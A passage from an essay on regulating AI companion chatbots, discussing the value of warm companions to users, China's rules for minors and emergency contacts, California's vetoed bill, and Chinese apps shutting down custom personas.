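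Another objection is that cautious systems will deprive people of real help. A user quoted in *"Death" of a Chatbot* had "never felt so heard, so understood", and her conversations with a companion led her to realise that she was transgender. Another user's companion gave her the confidence to come out, and she then ended the relationship with it because she didn't want to spend her life "hiding in a digital space". A curt system with a warning label might have helped neither of them. *Harmful Traits* also cites evidence that voice assistants show promise in helping autistic teenagers manage daily routines and practise conversation. These examples are reasons not to make companions cold, but they are compatible with limits on apparent need, since a companion can listen well without claiming to suffer when its user leaves.

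Limits for children can reasonably be stricter. China forbids providers to offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses other services of this kind. In 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have prohibited offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. He feared it would amount to a total ban, and argued that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely.

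Rules for minors also affect adults, because companies have to find out which users are minors. Chinese apps can check a phone number or national ID, but *Just Security* reports that children get around this by registering with an adult's number or ID. China's measures also require providers to collect necessary information, such as a user's age and a guardian or emergency contact, and to alert that contact if the user's life is clearly in danger. This could save a life, but it could also deter adults who confide in a chatbot because there is no one they would want the company to call.

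A vague rule can hurt the people it is meant to protect. When Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest AI apps, shut down their custom personas because of the measures, they gave about ten days' notice. Some parents were relieved, but some users had spent years training a persona to speak like a dead relative or partner, and they mourned the persona as well. The measures did not order these closures, but the companies had to guess what "sustained emotional interaction" covered, and removing the personas was the safest choice for them.
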